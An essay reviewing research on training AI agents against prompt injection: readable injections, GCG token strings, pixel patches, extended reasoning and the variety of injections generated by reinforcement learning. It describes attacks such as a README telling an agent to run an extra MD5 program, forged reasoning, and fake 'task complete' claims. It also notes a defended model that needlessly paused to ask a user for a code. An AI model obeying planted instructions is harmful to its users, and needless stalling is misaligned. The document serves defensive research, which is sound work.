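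The attacks that still work resemble social engineering. In one, a software project's README file included a claim that the tests would pass only if the agent created and ran an extra program that used MD5, a weak hash function. The agent fixed the user's problem and also ran the program. The agent completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, which means many victims would see no obvious sign of an attack.

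### Does the protection reach strings and pixels?

SecPO was trained without images or meaningless text, so it is a useful test of whether a defense transfers to attacks that use them. Chen and colleagues report three relevant results.

GCG, the gradient-based search for token strings, succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 5.8% of the time after adversarial training with the SecPO loss and 8.7% after the same training with DPO. Both rates are low, but the two training runs differed only in the loss, so comparing them doesn't show that training on readable injections protects against token strings.

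A low success rate for GCG is also weak evidence that a model is secure. SecAlign looked secure against ordinary GCG until Checkpoint-GCG attacked it using copies of the model saved during training. SecPO's white-box tests used only GCG and an attack based on forged delimiters, which succeeded slightly more often against the model trained with the SecPO loss than against the one trained with DPO (10.6% versus 9.7%). The tests did not include Checkpoint-GCG or ASTRA, which steers the model's attention. An outsider could already run the version of Checkpoint-GCG that blends weights, because it needs only the defended and undefended models, and both are public.

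SecPO reduced the success rate of adaptive visual injections to 0%, while the model's score on questions about scanned documents fell only from 96.0% to 95.2%. But those injections were readable sentences written on the image, so the experiment shows only that training on typed instructions can carry over to instructions written on images. It didn't test optimized pixels, which need not contain any instruction for the model to recognize.

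In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues added a gradient-based attack to the training. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each fixed injection and changed them for five or ten steps to make the model obey the injection. The embeddings started as common words such as "the" and "of", but after that they didn't have to match any word. Adjusting embeddings is much faster than searching for real tokens, because embeddings can change smoothly. The researchers then trained the defended model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the resulting injections with the DPO loss.

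This did not improve on training with fixed text. Across six versions, fixed injections from SEP succeeded 2.2–7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after ordinary training on fixed injections. Some versions also made the model less capable. When the adjustable embeddings were placed between sentences and the attack ran for ten steps, the model scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, compared with 46.5% for the undefended model.

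Chen and colleagues tested continuous training against fixed, readable injections, so their experiment doesn't rule it out as a defense against meaningless inputs. Ordinary training had already brought the injections' success rate close to zero, leaving little room for improvement. Training on optimized embeddings would be more likely to help against GCG or against pixel patterns, which, like embeddings, can be adjusted smoothly, but the comparison includes neither attack.

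### Mixing both kinds in training

Research on jailbreaks more directly supports training on a mixture of attacks. *MixAT* (2025) combines continuous attacks on embeddings with discrete attacks on text, and reports significantly more robust models than earlier methods produced. Those methods used either fast continuous attacks or a small number of slow discrete ones, which limited how well they generalized.

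A chatbot can defend against a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent facing an injection has to ignore one passage and keep using the text around it. A training mixture that teaches a model to refuse odd inputs could therefore make an agent useless. That may be part of what went wrong in Chen and colleagues' continuous experiment, which also combined optimized embeddings with readable text. Another possible cause is that only the embeddings adapted to the model, while the readable text came from fixed templates.

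A large company could easily afford to add discrete gradient attacks to training. Chen and colleagues ruled them out because even the fastest take about a minute per example on one GPU. For 19,157 examples, that is about 320 GPU-hours. SecPO's own run on Llama took 288, so adding the attacks would roughly double the computing bill. The harder problem is that the fastest gradient attacks may be too weak to teach the model much.

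For images, a developer could instead train only the vision encoder, the network that converts pixels into numbers for the language model. In adversarial training, an attack alters each image slightly, and the encoder learns to produce nearly the same numbers as for the original. An optimized pattern would then have much less effect on the numbers the language model receives. A command written in large letters would still come through, as it should, because the agent needs to read text on the screen. To protect against that command, the developer would have to train the language model, as in SecPO.

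This division of labor is attractive, but the encoder would have to withstand larger changes than Tramèr and Boneh trained against. They trained their CIFAR10 networks on spread-out changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value. The altered product photos that redirected shopping agents used up to 8 levels, and the patches in *AgentHijack* used about 32. The two protections might also interfere with each other. Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of attack, may be robust to neither. Retraining an agent's encoder changes the numbers that the language model receives for every image, including images of written commands, so a developer would have to retest both protections.

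### Does more reasoning help against any attack?

A defense that doesn't depend on examples of attacks would avoid the problem of choosing which ones to train on. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer before answering. This made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero. There were important exceptions, but the OpenAI team had done no adversarial training for these tasks and didn't adjust the method to the form of the attack.

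Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But they also found that if the intermediate reasoning is accessible, more reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. One likely reason is that longer reasoning contains more places where a secret or a harmful step can appear. This matters for agents whose reasoning is logged or displayed where others can view it. Forged reasoning was also the most effective attack in Ye and colleagues' experiments, so a model that relies on its reasoning gives attackers something to imitate.

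*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning improves robustness more when the parts of an attacked input closely resemble the model's training data. Models that are already robust therefore gain the most. If this is right, extra reasoning complements adversarial training but can't replace it. An agent trained on readable injections should benefit from thinking longer about a suspicious email, but it might benefit very little when the attack is a pixel pattern unlike anything in its training.

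The limited evidence on meaningless strings in agents fits that prediction. When Hofer and colleagues transferred GCG injections to Qwen3-235B, extended reasoning reduced the success rate by only about 3 percentage points for injections built for one task and 7 points for those built for many. The model had no special training, so these results don't show how much extended reasoning would help a hardened model.

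Training on better attacks still helps when the model reasons. Chen and colleagues used their optimized injections in SecOPD, a different defensive training method, and tested Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning switched on. Attacks on DTaP-Bench succeeded 48.4% of the time after training with SecOPD's original injections, compared with 15.5% after training with the optimized ones.

### Thousands of copies of one trick

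Even if strong training attacks help, adding more of them may not make an agent harder to hijack. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that in three of four tests, agents retrained on a bigger collection of injections were easier to hijack than those retrained on a smaller one. This compares agents trained on different collections, so it doesn't mean that training made the agents worse than they had been before.

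The result comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They used two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that train a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections. (Chen and colleagues also used PISmith, as the trained attacker in their tests.) He and colleagues ran each tool against two small models on 560 practice tasks and put every injection that worked into a training set. They then trained the models on these sets, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of correct behavior. Finally, they tried three new attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best, along with results for a third tool that He and colleagues built.

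| Model and training | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | He and colleagues' injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is a difference between 19 tasks and 11. By a simple test, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The other three differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith are one or two tasks each. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783), so those results are weak evidence about the effect of collection size. The case that a bigger collection can be worse therefore depends mainly on one comparison.

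The last column is stronger evidence, and it shows that a larger collection of injections does no harm in itself. The tool from He and colleagues produced the largest collection for both models, with 8,299 injections for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama, and training on it gave the most secure agent in every row. Unlike the other tools, it rewards variety.

Rewarding an attacking model for each success does not encourage it to find a second trick once the first one works. For example, it can tell every agent that the user's task is already complete and change only the names and amounts. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these target wording. In the RL-Hammer experiments, the attacker earned its diversity reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training an agent on thousands of the resulting attacks may therefore fix one weakness and leave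 others open.

He and colleagues tried to measure variety of method instead. A language model describes in general terms how each successful injection redirects the agent. An algorithm then condenses all the descriptions into 32 basic strategies, such as pretending that a task is finished or disguising an order as an item on a to-do list. For a new injection d, a grading model estimates how fully the known strategies D explain it, which gives a score ES(D, d) between 0 and 1. The attacking model earns an extra reward of

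r = s × (1 − ES(D, d)),

where s is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed. Repeating a known trick in new words earns almost nothing. The tool updates its list of strategies every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon loses its value as well.

By this measure, RL-Hammer's collection from Qwen3-4B explained at most about 20% of how a set of unseen attacks worked, while the new tool's collection reached about 60%. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgments, and the tools also differed in how many injections they collected. He et al. therefore present lack of variety as a likely but unproven cause of the gap.

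Variety in the training attacks may also explain why SecPO's training carried over to searches not used in training. Chen and colleagues started every search from several different pretexts, and the defended model changed throughout training, so a single trick could not keep working. They did not measure variety, so this is only a plausible reading of their results.

A varied set of readable injections still covers only one family of attacks. The measure used by He and colleagues depends on a verbal explanation of how an injection persuades the agent, and an optimized string may have no such explanation. They also left gradient attacks out of their tests, reasoning that tool calls interrupt the chain of calculations needed to compute a gradient. Hofer and colleagues had already avoided this problem by optimizing for only the agent's next reply.

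### An experiment that would answer the question

None of these studies trains one agent on both kinds of attack and then tests it against strong versions of both. The components for such an experiment already exist, including a training target that fits both kinds. SecPO's equation for the ideal model requires only that the model behave the same on an attacked input as on the clean one. This applies equally to an email with a planted instruction and a screenshot with an optimized patch, as long as the developer has the clean version.

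Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, train toward this target even more directly. Their model learns to match the probabilities the undefended model gives for every next token on the clean input, whether or not its own copy contains an injection. On AgentDojo, this lowered the success rate of fixed injections against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and reduced ordinary task completion by only one percentage point. They did not test adaptive attacks.

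No training can reach this target when an attacker has replaced a fact, such as the time of a workshop, because the true fact appears nowhere in the model's input. The experiment should therefore leave out attacks that only supply false facts.

A suitable starting point is Qwen3.6-27B, which accepts images and has public weights. The experimenters would train four versions with the same loss, number of examples and amount of computing:

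- one on fixed injections, as a baseline;
- one on readable injections that a search optimizes against the current model;
- one on meaningless strings and pixel patches that gradients optimize against the current model;
- one on an equal mixture of the readable and the meaningless attacks.

Training should include text attacks with many different pretexts. It should also include patches of many sizes, in many positions and page layouts, because a model could otherwise learn to resist a patch only in one corner of the screen.

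The tests should use attacks that the models were not trained on. For readable text, these could be the genetic search and human attackers. For strings, they should include ASTRA and Checkpoint-GCG, and for images, patches optimized from scratch against each finished model. Every attack should have the same goals, such as sending a particular email, and count as successful only if the action takes place. Otherwise, success rates might differ between the families only because one had an easier goal.

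The attackers should also be free to combine methods, such as by putting a readable instruction in an email and a patch in the image beside it. Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier lost more than 20 points of accuracy to a combination of attacks, though it had held up fairly well against each one alone. The main result should be the share of cases in which *any* attack succeeds, because an average over the two families could look good even if one of them defeats the model every time.

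Testing with gradient attacks alone can make a model look more robust than it is. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier on three kinds of noise, it appeared robust because its gradients had become useless to an attacker, a problem called gradient masking. Attacks that didn't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The agent experiment should therefore include gradient-free searches over strings and pixels, and attacks carried over from the other three versions.

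Security comparisons mean little unless the four models are equally useful. In He and colleagues' experiments, imitation training on RL-Hammer's injections left Llama-3.1-8B with a fairly low hijacking rate, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.2% to 15.5%. The experimenters could choose versions of each model, saved at different points in training, that complete the same share of ordinary tasks to within one or two percentage points.

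Those ordinary tasks must include some that require the agent to act on what it reads, because a benchmark without them would miss some of the damage a defense can do. Dhouib and colleagues describe a defended model that was changing a password for a user. The tools had returned the verification code, but the model stopped and asked the user for it, even though the user had told it to finish the job alone.

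The test also needs more cases than most of these studies used. Distinguishing a 5% loss rate from a 10% one takes about 430 cases per model, but Chen and colleagues' adaptive test used 80 and He and colleagues' used 40.

If the version trained only on readable injections also resists strings and patches, developers can skip the more compute-intensive gradient attacks. If the mixed version resists each kind of attack as well as the version trained only on that kind, one regime can cover both. If the mixed version does clearly worse when the versions are equally useful, and longer training doesn't fix this, the conflict that Tramèr and Boneh found in image classifiers probably extends to agents.
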